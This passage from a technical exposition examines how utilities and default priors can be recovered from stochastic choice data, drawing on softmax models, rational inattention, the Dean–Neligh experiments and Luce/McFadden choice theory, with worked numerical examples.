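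On an infinite set, KL(p||p0) can be infinite even if the prior is positive everywhere. This happens, for example, when the target is proportional to 1/n² and the prior is (1/2)^n. The formula still gives a utility, (n ln 2 − 2 ln n)/β, that reproduces the target. But the target does not maximise the objective, which is again undefined there because it equals infinity minus infinity.

### Measuring the prior

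The most direct way to find the prior is to observe the chooser when utility does not affect its choices. As β approaches 0, the softmax distribution approaches p0, so Ortega and Braun describe the prior as the behaviour of an actor without resources. Giving every state the same utility also yields p0. Designers can often run a system before they give it any reward, and developers of language models keep a copy of the model from that stage as a reference for the prior.

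It is harder to ensure that nothing is at stake with people, because they keep their tastes even when an experimenter stops paying them. The commuter will still prefer a warm train to a cold bus when somebody else pays for both, so her choices will reflect that preference as well as her default.

An alternative is to separate the default from the options. Suppose a shopper choosing between products X and Y tends to take whatever is on the left. The shopper chooses X 70 percent of the time when it is on the left and 45 percent of the time when it is on the right. The log-odds of choosing X are 0.847 and −0.201. Their average, 0.323, is β times the utility gap between the products, and half of their difference, 0.524, is the effect of position. With no preference between the products, the shopper would choose the one on the left about 63 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the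 default depends only on position. If the shopper also has a habit of buying X, the estimated utility gap will include the effect of that habit.

Physical base rates can help when the chooser is not available for experiments. The animal's prior came from the areas of the marsh, wood and meadow, and a machine's might come from how it drifts when nobody controls it. Such a prior will be wrong if it misdescribes undirected movement. For example, an animal that wandered at random from a den in the marsh would spend more than 10 percent of its time in the marsh, which is the marsh's share of the area. If the analyst uses area as the prior, the animal will seem to like marshes more than it does.

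The prior could also be past behaviour. Evans and Prokopenko model buyers and sellers in the Sydney housing market, and in one version the prior for each year is the previous year's distribution of actions. This makes sense if people start from what they did last time and adjust, but it changes what the recovered utility means. A chooser who produces (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) every year would appear indifferent between the states, because it never departs from its prior. If it had a constant preference for one state over another, the odds of choosing the preferred state over the other would grow by the same factor each year. For example, a chooser with constant preferences that started from a uniform prior and produced (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the first year would produce (0.105, 0.237, 0.658) in the second, and would eventually choose C almost every time.

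A prior taken from past behaviour can also reflect earlier preferences. If the old distribution was a softmax of an old utility function, the new distribution is a softmax of the old and new utilities combined. The commuter may take the bus because the stop is outside her door, but she may have chosen the house because she likes buses. Whether her fondness for buses belongs in the prior or in the utility depends on the decision under study. It makes sense to treat the location of her house as given when predicting tomorrow's journey, but not when predicting where she will live next.

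Evans and Prokopenko acknowledge that with two actions the prior is redundant. In their basic model, the utility of selling is x − μ and that of buying is −(x − μ), where x is the rate of return and μ is the return at which the two are equally good. Suppose a trader sells 70 percent of the time by default and 1/β is 0.05. This trader behaves exactly like one who buys and sells equally often by default and whose μ is 2.1 percentage points lower. They argue that the prior is still worth keeping separate because it is known before the analysis begins, while μ is a result of the analysis. This is a good reason if somebody has measured the prior independently, but fitting the model to data cannot measure it.

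### Two levels of stakes

We can also recover the prior without ever observing it, by watching the same chooser at two known levels of stakes. Write p1 and p2 for the distributions at inverse temperatures β1 and β2, where β2 is larger. (Multiplying every utility by k has the same effect as multiplying β by k, so we can treat higher stakes as a higher β.) Taking logarithms of the two softmax formulas gives

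log p1(s) = log p0(s) + β1 u(s) − log Z1

log p2(s) = log p0(s) + β2 u(s) − log Z2.

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the prior:

log p2(s) − log p1(s) = (β2 − β1) u(s) − log(Z2/Z1).

The last term is the same for every state, so the differences on the left determine u up to a constant. Putting this utility back into the first line gives log p0(s) up to another constant, which we can find because the prior must add to one. If the stakes double, the result simplifies to

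p0(s) ∝ p1(s)² / p2(s).

Suppose the chooser's distribution changes from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.331, 0.373, 0.296) when the stakes double. Squaring each original probability and dividing by the corresponding new one gives 0.121, 0.241 and 0.845, which rescale to the prior (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The prior can't be uniform, because a uniform prior would have produced (0.105, 0.237, 0.658) at the doubled stakes.

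If we know only the ratio of the two stakes, we can recover the prior and the product β1 u(s), which is as much as one record and a known prior would give us. If we know only that the second stakes were higher, we cannot recover the prior, but we can recover the ranking of the states and the relative sizes of the utility gaps between them. In the example, A is best, C is worst and B's utility is 72 percent of the way from C's to A's, whatever the ratio.

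The method needs a lot of data because it extrapolates from two positive stakes levels back to zero. With 1,000 independent choices at each level, β1 times the utility gap between A and C is 1.03, with a standard error of about 0.12. The log-odds of A against C in the prior are −1.95, with a standard error of about 0.19. If the second stakes level is only 10 percent higher than the first, the standard error of β1 times the utility gap grows to about 1.2, which is larger than the 1.03 being estimated.

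An experimenter can also easily make the mistake of scaling only part of the utility. Suppose each option comes with a cash payment and the experimenter doubles the payments. The chooser's tastes for the options themselves don't change, so the comparison recovers only the utility of the money, and the calculation treats those tastes as part of the prior.

A lottery can scale all utility differences between options by the same factor. The chooser names an option, and the experimenter carries out the choice with probability q. Otherwise the outcome comes from a fixed random draw that doesn't depend on the option named. The expected utility of naming s is then q u(s) plus a term that is the same for every s, so raising q from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the utility differences, whether they come from money or tastes. This assumes that the chooser evaluates the lottery by its expected utility, and that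 its default for naming options doesn't depend on q.

The default and the penalty for departing from it must stay the same at both levels of stakes. People may concentrate harder when more is at stake, in which case doubling the payoffs more than doubles β u(s). A third level tests this, because the log-odds between any two states should change linearly with the stakes. In the example, tripling the original stakes should give about (0.462, 0.390, 0.147). A clear deviation from linearity would show that one of the assumptions is wrong, though it wouldn't show which.

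Cao and colleagues prove a parallel result for choices that unfold over time. With entropy regularisation, one record of behaviour is not enough to recover the reward, but observers can recover it up to a constant if they see the chooser act on it under two different discount factors, which set how much later rewards count. Seeing the chooser act in two sufficiently different environments can also be enough. However, using an entropy term amounts to assuming a uniform default over actions, so varying the conditions serves a different purpose in their result than it does here.

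### Preferences and the way a chooser pursues them

The conflict between prior and utility is a special case of a more general problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes that the chooser acts optimally, and the ambiguity comes from different rewards that make the same behaviour optimal. Observing the chooser in more environments can remove much of this ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers a chooser of unknown rationality. It splits behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the chooser's skills, biases and mistakes.

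Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Considering only planners that respond sensibly to rewards isn't enough to solve the problem, as the earlier proof about priors shows. For any fixed prior, a softmax chooser makes a state more likely when its utility rises, but we can still fit any utility function to the target by adjusting the prior.

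Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three degenerate pairs come close to this minimum:

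- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the chooser does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1

Reversing the signs of both the true reward function and the planner's response to it gives a pair about as complex as the true pair. The softmax model has similar extremes. The prior alone, with equal utilities, can explain the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and so can utilities alone, with a uniform prior. Each explanation needs one list of numbers. If the truth involves both habit (a non-uniform prior) and taste (unequal utilities), it needs two lists, so a rule that favours simplicity would reject it.

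Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the degenerate pairs, and they support this with informal arguments. One is about anchoring, where irrelevant numbers affect what people are willing to pay. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong the effect is for each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they concede that the true pair could be the shortest in a contrived language.

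Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation must be supplemented with *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions. Specifying a prior over states is a modest assumption of this kind, and so is the two-stakes method's premise that the default stays constant. Without that premise, the same choices could come from a chooser that is indifferent between A, B and C at both levels and whose default changes from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.331, 0.373, 0.296) when the stakes double.

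*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the same result, compares such preferences to two theories of physics that make identical predictions. No evidence can change the theories' relative probability, and either works equally well for prediction. But which preferences we assume matters a lot if we want to help the chooser. A helper who assumes a uniform prior would give the chooser C, while one who assumes the prior (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) would give it A. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that shows how bad such errors can be. If any reward function is possible, then whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause.

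### Utility that depends on circumstances

Expected utility theory has a similar ambiguity between beliefs and utilities, even for a chooser without any penalty. The walker in the earlier example believes that the chance of rain is 0.6, and for her taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. We could instead say that she believes the chance of rain is only 0.3, but that everything that happens in rain matters twice as much. If we also multiply the utilities for dry weather by 0.4/0.7, taking the umbrella is still worth 5 and leaving it is still worth 4.

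| | Utility in rain | Utility when dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, chance of rain 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No umbrella, chance of rain 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Umbrella, chance of rain 0.3 | 10 | 2.86 | 5 |
| No umbrella, chance of rain 0.3 | 0 | 5.71 | 4 |

Every other option would also keep its expected utility, because each belief appears only multiplied by a utility, and halving the belief while doubling the utility leaves the product unchanged. We therefore cannot infer the walker's beliefs from the walker's choices unless we restrict how utility may vary with the weather. Leonard Savage's classical theory does this by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in all circumstances. This assumption is doubtful when, for example, illness changes what money is worth to someone.

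Raising the stakes does not resolve this ambiguity, because doubling all the utilities gives expected utilities of 10 and 8 under both descriptions of the walker. By contrast, higher stakes change exp(β u(s)) but not p0(s) for a softmax chooser, so the two-stakes method can separate the two factors. A weather forecast wouldn't reveal the walker's beliefs either, because updating on it multiplies the odds of rain by the same factor in both descriptions, so both still rank the options the same way.

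## When the default depends on beliefs about the world

So far the default has been fixed and independent of the chooser's beliefs. In *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims developed from 1998 onwards, the default depends on those beliefs. The chooser doesn't know its circumstances and must decide how much effort to spend on finding out. The less it finds out, the more it relies on what it already believed, so it often takes an option that looked good in advance even when that option is bad. The theory implies that the default equals the chooser's average behaviour, which an observer can measure by counting its choices.

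### Paying for information

Let w be the circumstances, such as the traffic on a given morning, and let a be an option, such as taking the bus. Each combination leads to an outcome with utility u(a,w). The chooser holds a belief g(w) about the circumstances and picks P(a|w), the probability of taking each option in each circumstance. Its average choice frequencies are

P(a) = Σ g(w) P(a|w), summed over w.

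If the chooser learns nothing, P(a|w) is the same in every circumstance and equals P(a). The more it learns, the more its choices can vary with w. Rational inattention measures this variation by the average relative entropy between P(a|w) and P(a), which is called *mutual information*, and charges for it at the rate 1/β. The chooser maximises

Σ g(w) Σ P(a|w) u(a,w) − (1/β) Σ g(w) KL(P(·|w)||P(·)).

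Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), explain why this formula needs no separate term for what the chooser reads or hears. The chooser gains nothing by distinguishing two pieces of news that lead to the same choice, so the best strategy gathers only the information that the choice reveals. They motivate the penalty by imagining that the chooser asks yes-or-no questions and loses a fixed amount of utility for each one, since mutual information is proportional to the expected number of questions.

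Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, derive the same penalty from rules for scoring forecasts. One rule is that a forecast must get the same total score whether it is graded all at once or in stages. This argument is about evaluating forecasts, so it gives little reason to expect human effort to follow the formula.

### How beliefs determine the default

We can solve the problem with the results for a fixed default. For any distribution q over the options,

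Σ g(w) KL(P(·|w)||q) = Σ g(w) KL(P(·|w)||P(·)) + KL(P(·)||q).

The last term is zero when q equals P(a) and positive otherwise, so the average choice frequencies are the cheapest possible default. A rationally inattentive chooser therefore behaves like a softmax chooser who also gets to pick its own default. Within each circumstance it faces the ordinary forward problem, which gives Matějka and McKay's formula:

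P(a|w) = P(a) exp(β u(a,w)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ P(b) exp(β u(b,w)), summed over all options b.

This doesn't yet tell us P(a), which appears on both sides. To find it, we use the earlier result that the value of a softmax problem is (1/β) log Z. The chooser picks the P(a) that maximises the average of this value over its beliefs, (1/β) Σ g(w) log Z(w). At the optimum, every option that the chooser ever takes satisfies

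Σ g(w) exp(β u(a,w)) / Z(w) = 1.

Matějka and McKay prove that this condition is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because always taking the same option satisfies it, however bad the option is. In *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018) add the missing requirement that the same sum be at most 1 for every option the chooser never takes.

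The default P(a) is uniform if swapping the options' labels would leave the chooser's belief about their payoffs unchanged. The payoffs must also sometimes differ, or the solution is not unique. The formula then reduces to the ordinary softmax. Jaynes's argument from ignorance applies here because the ignorance is the chooser's rather than the analyst's.

Beliefs also settle the problem of the red and blue buses. Matějka and McKay show that if the chooser knows that two options always have the same payoff, it treats them as one. Adding a red bus therefore leaves the train's share unchanged, and nobody has to adjust the prior by hand.

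### A commuter who can check the traffic

Suppose a commuter can take the bus or the train. The bus is faster on the 80 percent of mornings when the road is clear, and the train is faster on the 20 percent when the road is jammed. She knows these probabilities and can check the traffic before she leaves, but checking takes effort. Taking the faster option is worth 1 and taking the slower one is worth 0.

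Solving the condition for P(a) gives

P(bus) = 0.8 + 0.6/(exp(β) − 1),

as long as this is below 1, which requires exp(β) > 4, or β > ln 4 ≈ 1.386. At or below that threshold, she always takes the bus.

| β | Bus, on average | Bus when the road is clear | Bus when it is jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 or less | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.984 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.996 | 0.073 |

At β = 2 she learns enough to be 88 percent sure that she has picked the faster option, whether she takes the bus or the train. In this example the figure is exp(β)/(1 + exp(β)), which doesn't depend on her initial belief. At β = 1 the formula gives 73 percent, but she is already 80 percent sure that the bus is faster, so checking isn't worthwhile.

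She could also find the best default by trial and error. Suppose β = 2 and her starting default is to take the train 1 percent of the time. Under the formula, she then takes it 1.5 percent of the time on average. If she makes that her new default and keeps repeating the process, the figure climbs to 10.6 percent and stays there. This procedure is called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. In an earlier example, a chooser that adopted last year's behaviour as its default drifted towards always choosing C. Here the drift stops because the train is still the better choice on jammed mornings.

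Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors*, built simulated agents that learn their defaults in a similar way. A neural network proposes an action, the agent searches for a better one, and the network trains on the agent's final choice. In a task with six circumstances, they also tried agents with several learned defaults to choose from. The extra defaults helped more when the agents had more search steps.

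### Recovering utility from average frequencies

Rearranging Matějka and McKay's formula for any two options a and b gives

β [u(a,w) − u(b,w)] = log[P(a|w)/P(b|w)] − log[P(a)/P(b)].

Everything on the right is a frequency that an observer can count if they know the circumstances each time. These frequencies therefore identify the differences in utility between options within each circumstance, up to the scale β. Utilities in different circumstances still cannot be compared, as with the commutes and lunches earlier.

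For the commuter at β = 2, the log-odds of bus against train are 4.13 when the road is clear and 0.13 when it is jammed. Subtracting the average log-odds, 2.13, gives 2 and −2, which are the correct utility gaps multiplied by β. An analyst who assumed a uniform default would skip the subtraction and conclude that she slightly prefers the bus even when the road is jammed.

The subtraction is correct only if her belief matches the frequencies in the data. If the observer recorded equal numbers of clear and jammed mornings, the average share of the bus would be 0.758 instead of 0.894, and the recovered gaps would be 2.99 and −1.01. An observer who knows her belief can correct this by reweighting the records. If her belief is unknown, the observer again cannot separate it from her utility, because any belief that gives both circumstances positive probability fits her choices perfectly, with a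 different pair of gaps for each belief. Only the difference between the two gaps, 4, stays the same.

The formula also assumes that the chooser has optimised its default. A commuter with β = 2 whose habitual default is fixed at an even split between bus and train would take the bus on 88 percent of clear mornings and 12 percent of jammed ones. If we mistook her for a rationally inattentive chooser, we would recover gaps of 1.01 and −2.99. We could tell the two kinds of commuter apart if roadworks made jams more common. On jammed mornings, the habitual commuter would choose as before, while the rationally inattentive one would take the train more often.

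An optimised default also complicates prediction. If the stakes double, raising β from 2 to 4, we would predict from the old default that she takes the bus on 13 percent of jammed mornings. She actually takes it on 7 percent, because her default changes too. The two-stakes method from the previous section fails for the same reason. With these two values of β, it gives gaps of 1.33 and −2.67 instead of 2 and −2.

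Economists have begun to estimate such models from market data. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) treats the average choice probability and the cost of information as unknowns that can vary with the characteristics of the market. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, adds a second difficulty for the chooser, who may find it hard to identify the options. This difficulty pulls choices towards whatever is most common in the surroundings, so an option's popularity may partly reflect how often people come across it.

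### Options that are never chosen

With a fixed default, a softmax chooser takes every option in its repertoire some of the time. A rationally inattentive chooser may drop options altogether, as the commuter drops the train when β is below ln 4. Her choices then give no log-odds to work with, only an inequality. If she always takes the bus, Caplin, Dean and Leahy's condition becomes

Σ g(w) exp(β [u(train,w) − u(bus,w)]) ≤ 1.

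Suppose we know that β = 1 and that the train is worse by 1 on clear mornings. Then its advantage on jammed mornings is at most 1.26 (the true value is 1). The inequality sets no lower limit, so the train could also be far worse than the bus in a jam. For a commuter who had no way of checking the traffic, the upper limit would be 4, because she would always take the bus as long as the train's advantage in a jam was below that.

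Caplin, Dean and Leahy call the options chosen at least some of the time the *consideration set*. In one of their examples, a shopper faces ten products. One is good and worth 1, and the other nine are worth 0. Each product is 80 percent as likely to be the good one as the product before it. At β = 1 the shopper only ever buys one of the first three, although there is a 45 percent chance that the good product is among the other seven. Each of the three has about a 31 percent chance of being good when the shopper buys it, even though their initial chances differed.

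An option can also leave the consideration set and return as β rises. Another example has a safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. At β = 1/30, when information is very heavily penalised, the chooser always takes the safe option. At β = 1/20 it uses all six options, at β = 1/2 only the risky ones, and at β = 1 all six again. At low β the chooser takes the safe option to avoid learning, while at β = 1 it takes the safe option when all the risky ones turn out to be bad. An observer who saw the chooser only at β = 1/2 might wrongly conclude that the safe option is worthless.

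### Do people adjust their attention?

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed tests of whether choices are consistent with *any* cost of information, and found in simple experiments that people adjust their attention to incentives. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, used such tests in four experiments with students at New York University and Columbia. They also tested the entropy-based cost specifically. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen, and their payoff from each option depended on the number of red ones. Participants knew the probabilities in advance and had no time limit, so they could always choose correctly by counting the balls.

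In their first experiment, Dean and Neligh tested whether adding an option can make an existing one more popular. This cannot happen with a softmax chooser whose default is fixed, or in the random utility models that economists commonly use. There were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Option a paid 50 points for certain, and option b paid slightly more than a with 51 red balls and less with 49. Each point gave a one-percentage-point chance of winning $20. The 28 participants therefore had little to gain from looking closely. Dean and Neligh then added option c, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This made it worth finding out how many red balls there were, and participants who concluded that there were 51 had a reason to take b. The share choosing b when there were 51 red balls rose from 28 to 56 percent.

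### Where the entropy-based cost fails

In the second experiment, 52 participants said which of the two numbers they were looking at, for a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. The two answers were interchangeable, so the model predicts an ordinary softmax in which the log-odds of a correct answer are β times the reward. Accuracy at 5 points was 67 percent, which would imply fewer than one error in 100,000 at 95 points, but accuracy at 95 points was 75 percent. Recovering utilities from these log-odds with a constant β would make 95 points worth only about 1.6 times as much as 5.

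The slow response also appeared within individuals, so it can't be explained only by averaging across people with different costs. Of 221 comparisons between reward levels, 66 showed a response significantly slower than the model predicts, and 8 showed a faster one. Caplin and Dean had earlier reported the same weak response to incentives in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*.

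The results make sense if a quick look at the screen takes almost no effort and further accuracy takes much more. Dean and Neligh got a much better fit by modelling the cost of information as mutual information raised to a power of about 4.2, so that doubling the information multiplies its cost by about 19. Matějka and McKay point out that their formula still holds for such a cost if we replace 1/β with the marginal cost of information at the optimum. We can therefore still recover the relative sizes of the utility gaps within a single choice problem, but we can't compare gaps between problems with different stakes, because β changes with the stakes.

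The third experiment varied the belief. The 54 participants earned $10 for correctly distinguishing 47 red balls from 53, and the probability of 47 was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85. The prize never changed, so the recovery formula should give the same gap in utility between right and wrong answers every time. Applied to the average frequencies that Dean and Neligh report, it gives the following gaps (multiplied by β):

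| Probability of 47 | Answered "47" when it was 47 | Answered "47" when it was 53 | Recovered gap, 47 | Recovered gap, 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.64 |
| 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.69 |

The formula does well for the first two beliefs and worse for the others. It still does better than a uniform default, which in the last row would give 2.31 for 47 and −0.04 for 53, as if participants didn't care about being right when there were 53. Some of the remaining error may come from averaging over people, since those with high costs should stop looking at the screen once the belief is lopsided enough.

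Dean and Neligh tested this last prediction for each person, using their accuracy at even odds to work out who should always give the likelier answer, as the commuter does below ln 4. When the probability of 47 was 0.75, only 27 percent of those people did so, compared with 7 percent of those who should have kept using both answers. The difference is in the predicted direction, but an inequality based on a never-chosen option may be hard to apply to real people, since most of those who should have dropped an answer kept giving it. Dean and Neligh add that the test would understate how well the theory does if some screens were easier to read than others.

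The fourth experiment revealed the most serious problem for recovering utility. The number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 possible values, centred around 50, and the 23 participants earned $10 for saying which half of the range it was in. Under the entropy-based cost, accuracy depends only on payoffs, so it should be the same for 51 red balls as for 60. But each additional ball away from the middle raised the chance of a correct answer by about 3 percentage points. The answer is easier to see when there are 60 red balls, but an observer using the formula would infer that people care more about being right in that case. Unlike the weak response to incentives, this error distorts comparisons within a single choice problem. Dean and Neligh fit the data better with a cost that makes neighbouring numbers harder to tell apart, but an analyst who uses such a cost must first know which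 circumstances resemble each other.

### Fixed capacity and misjudged attention

Sims's 2003 version of the theory gives the chooser a fixed information capacity instead of a utility penalty for each unit of information. Higher stakes would then change what people attend to but not how much information they take in. With a fixed capacity, accuracy in the second experiment would have been the same at every reward, and an observer who assumed a constant β would have concluded that 95 points are worth no more than 5.

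Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) devised a general test of this idea in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. If capacity is fixed, the information someone uses at one reward level is also available at any other, so switching to it should never raise their expected payoff. But in Dean and Neligh's data, participants playing for 5 points would have earned about 6 percent more with the information they gathered when playing for 40. The test also rejected fixed capacity in experiments where people identified the most frequent shape or counted balls. It did not clearly reject fixed capacity when people judged the size of an angle, perhaps because looking at an angle for longer doesn't help much. Whether an observer can learn anything by varying the stakes may therefore depend on the task.

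People may also misjudge how much attention a task deserves. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues measured how much participants would pay to make a task easier, at different rewards for accuracy. In every experiment, participants would pay more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly judged what the easier task was worth to them. If the default reflects such misjudgements, it is not optimal, and subtracting average frequencies leaves part of the mistake in the recovered utilities.

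## Other models of noisy choice and what they imply for the recovered utility

Choices can follow softmax frequencies even when the chooser has no entropy penalty. Luce derived the same formula from a consistency condition on choices, and McFadden derived it from noise in the utilities. Other penalties or kinds of noise give different formulas, so observers who assume different models will recover different utilities from the same observed choices.

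### Luce's axiom

The central axiom of Luce's 1959 theory, which does not refer to effort or noise, is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It requires the odds between two options to be the same in every menu that contains both. If a chooser picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and C then becomes unavailable, the odds of A to B must stay at 2 to 3, so the chooser picks A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent.

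The axiom implies that every option has a fixed positive weight, and its probability in any menu is its weight divided by the total weight of the options in that menu. We can use the probabilities in the largest menu as the weights, since the axiom preserves their ratios in every smaller menu. Here the weights are 2, 3 and 5, or any positive multiple of these.

For a softmax chooser, Luce's weights are p0(s) exp(β u(s)), where p0 is the default distribution and u is the utility. An analyst who takes the logarithm of these weights as the utility in effect assumes that p0 is uniform and β = 1.

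### Noise in the utilities

In McFadden's 1974 derivation, the chooser always takes the option with the highest utility, but the observer sees only part of that utility. The utility of s is u(s) + ε(s), where the noise terms ε(s) are independent draws from a *Gumbel distribution*, which is bell-shaped with a longer right tail. The probability that a draw is at most x is exp(−exp(−βx)).

To see why this leads to the softmax, let

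T(s) = exp(−β(u(s) + ε(s))).

The option with the highest total utility has the smallest T. Substituting into the Gumbel formula shows that T(s) exceeds t with probability exp(−t exp(βu(s))). T(s) is therefore distributed like the waiting time for an alarm that is equally likely to go off at any moment, at an average rate of exp(βu(s)). When several such alarms run at once, each rings first with probability equal to its share of the total rate. With rates of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

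McFadden's chooser has no default distribution, but something like a prior appears when a state covers several variants. If a state s covers n variants with the same utility u(s) and independent noise, their weights add, so the state's weight is n exp(βu(s)), as if its prior were proportional to n.

The parameter β now describes the spread of the noise, whose standard deviation is about 1.28/β. In the running example with β = 1, the gap of 0.916 between A and C is smaller than one standard deviation. Giving the chooser more time to think might raise β if β measures effort, but would not make unobserved tastes less variable. The two theories also have different implications for how to help the chooser. If the noise represents real tastes, C is the best option only half of the time, so a helper who always supplied C would leave the chooser worse off the other half than if it had chosen for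 itself.

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, note that Gumbel noise and an entropy penalty are observationally equivalent, so we cannot tell from choice frequencies which theory is right. They cite separate evidence that people sometimes randomise on purpose. In an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, most participants picked different options when the same menu came up several times in a row, even though they knew it would be repeated. Many said they didn't know which option was best and didn't want to commit to one. This is hard to explain by tastes that change from minute to minute, but it doesn't show that the penalty is relative entropy.

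The recovered utility gaps depend on the assumed distribution of the noise. Suppose someone chooses X over Y 90 percent of the time and X over Z 99 percent of the time. The utility gap between X and Z is then 2.09 times the gap between X and Y with Gumbel noise, but 1.82 times with normally distributed noise, as in Thurstone's model.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The earlier example of the red and blue buses shows the flaw in Luce's axiom. The traveller divides journeys equally between a car and a blue bus. When a red bus is added that is identical except for its colour, the axiom requires the odds between the car and the blue bus to stay the same, so each vehicle gets a third of the journeys. McFadden's derivation gives the same implausible answer because it draws separate noise for each bus, which lets the traveller strongly prefer one bus to the other on a given morning. If both buses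 shared one draw, they would always tie, and the traveller would still choose the car half of the time.

Evans and Prokopenko say that a prior allows the model to avoid independence of irrelevant alternatives, but this is true only if the prior odds change when the red bus is added. Suppose the car always had twice the prior weight of each bus. The traveller would then have driven two thirds of the time when the blue bus was the only bus. Splitting the bus's weight between the duplicates gives the plausible answer, but it raises the prior odds of car to blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1, a change that the axiom forbids.

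An observer who sees frequencies of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, and assumes a uniform prior, will conclude that the car is better than either bus by (ln 2)/β, although the traveller is indifferent. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) avoids this mistake by applying Luce's rule to attributes. The chooser picks an attribute, such as being a bus, and then picks an option that has it, so adding a second bus doesn't change the probability of picking "bus".

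### Other convex penalties

*Perturbed utility stochastic traffic assignment* (2023) explains that, for a fixed menu, one can rewrite any model with additive noise as maximising expected utility minus some convex penalty. Gumbel noise corresponds to the entropy penalty, and other noise distributions to other penalties.

A large family of penalties has the form

D_f(p||p0) = Σ p0(s) f(p(s)/p0(s)),

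where f is a strictly convex function with f(1) = 0. Statisticians call these *f-divergences*. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives relative entropy. To recover utility under another penalty, we maximise Σ p(s) u(s) − (1/β) D_f(p||p0) with a Lagrange multiplier λ, as before. When we differentiate p0(s) f(p(s)/p0(s)) with respect to p(s), the factor p0(s) cancels, which leaves

u(s) − (1/β) f'(p(s)/p0(s)) − λ = 0.

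For every state with positive probability, therefore,

u(s) = (1/β) f'(p(s)/p0(s)) + constant.

For relative entropy, f'(t) is log t + 1, which gives the log-ratio formula. For the *chi-square* penalty, f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, so f'(t) is t − 1 and utility is linear in the ratio p/p0. The table applies these two penalties and a third, relative entropy with p and p0 swapped, to the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with a uniform prior, where the ratios are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5.

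| Penalty | f(t) | β × (B − A) | β × (C − A) | Position of B between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | t log t | 0.405 | 0.916 | 44% |
| Chi-square | (t − 1)²/2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Swapped relative entropy | −log t | 0.556 | 1.000 | 56% |

C has the highest recovered utility and A the lowest under all three penalties. Since f is strictly convex, f' is increasing, so a state with a higher ratio p/p0 always gets a higher utility. But the differences between utilities depend on f. If we treat the recovered numbers as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a chooser should prefer an even gamble between A and C to getting B for certain under the first two penalties, but should prefer B under the third.

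The three functions have the same curvature at t = 1, so they give nearly the same utilities when the target is close to the prior. They differ most for rare states. The utility gap between a state at its default frequency and one at a hundredth of its default frequency, multiplied by β, is 0.99 under chi-square, 4.6 under relative entropy and 99 under the swapped version. The assumed penalty therefore most affects the recovered utility of the states that an observer has the least data about.

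Under a chi-square penalty, the chooser can give a state zero probability. With a uniform prior, the target (0, 0.4, 0.6) is then possible, although no finite utility can produce it under relative entropy. C must be better than B by 0.6/β and better than A by at least 1.8/β, so an observer learns only a lower limit on how much worse A is.

Raising the stakes would help to distinguish the penalties:

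| Stakes | Relative entropy | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
| Doubled | (0.105, 0.237, 0.658) | (0.067, 0.267, 0.667) |
| Tripled | (0.050, 0.169, 0.781) | (0, 0.2, 0.8) |

The chi-square chooser stops choosing A once the stakes reach 2.5 times their original level.

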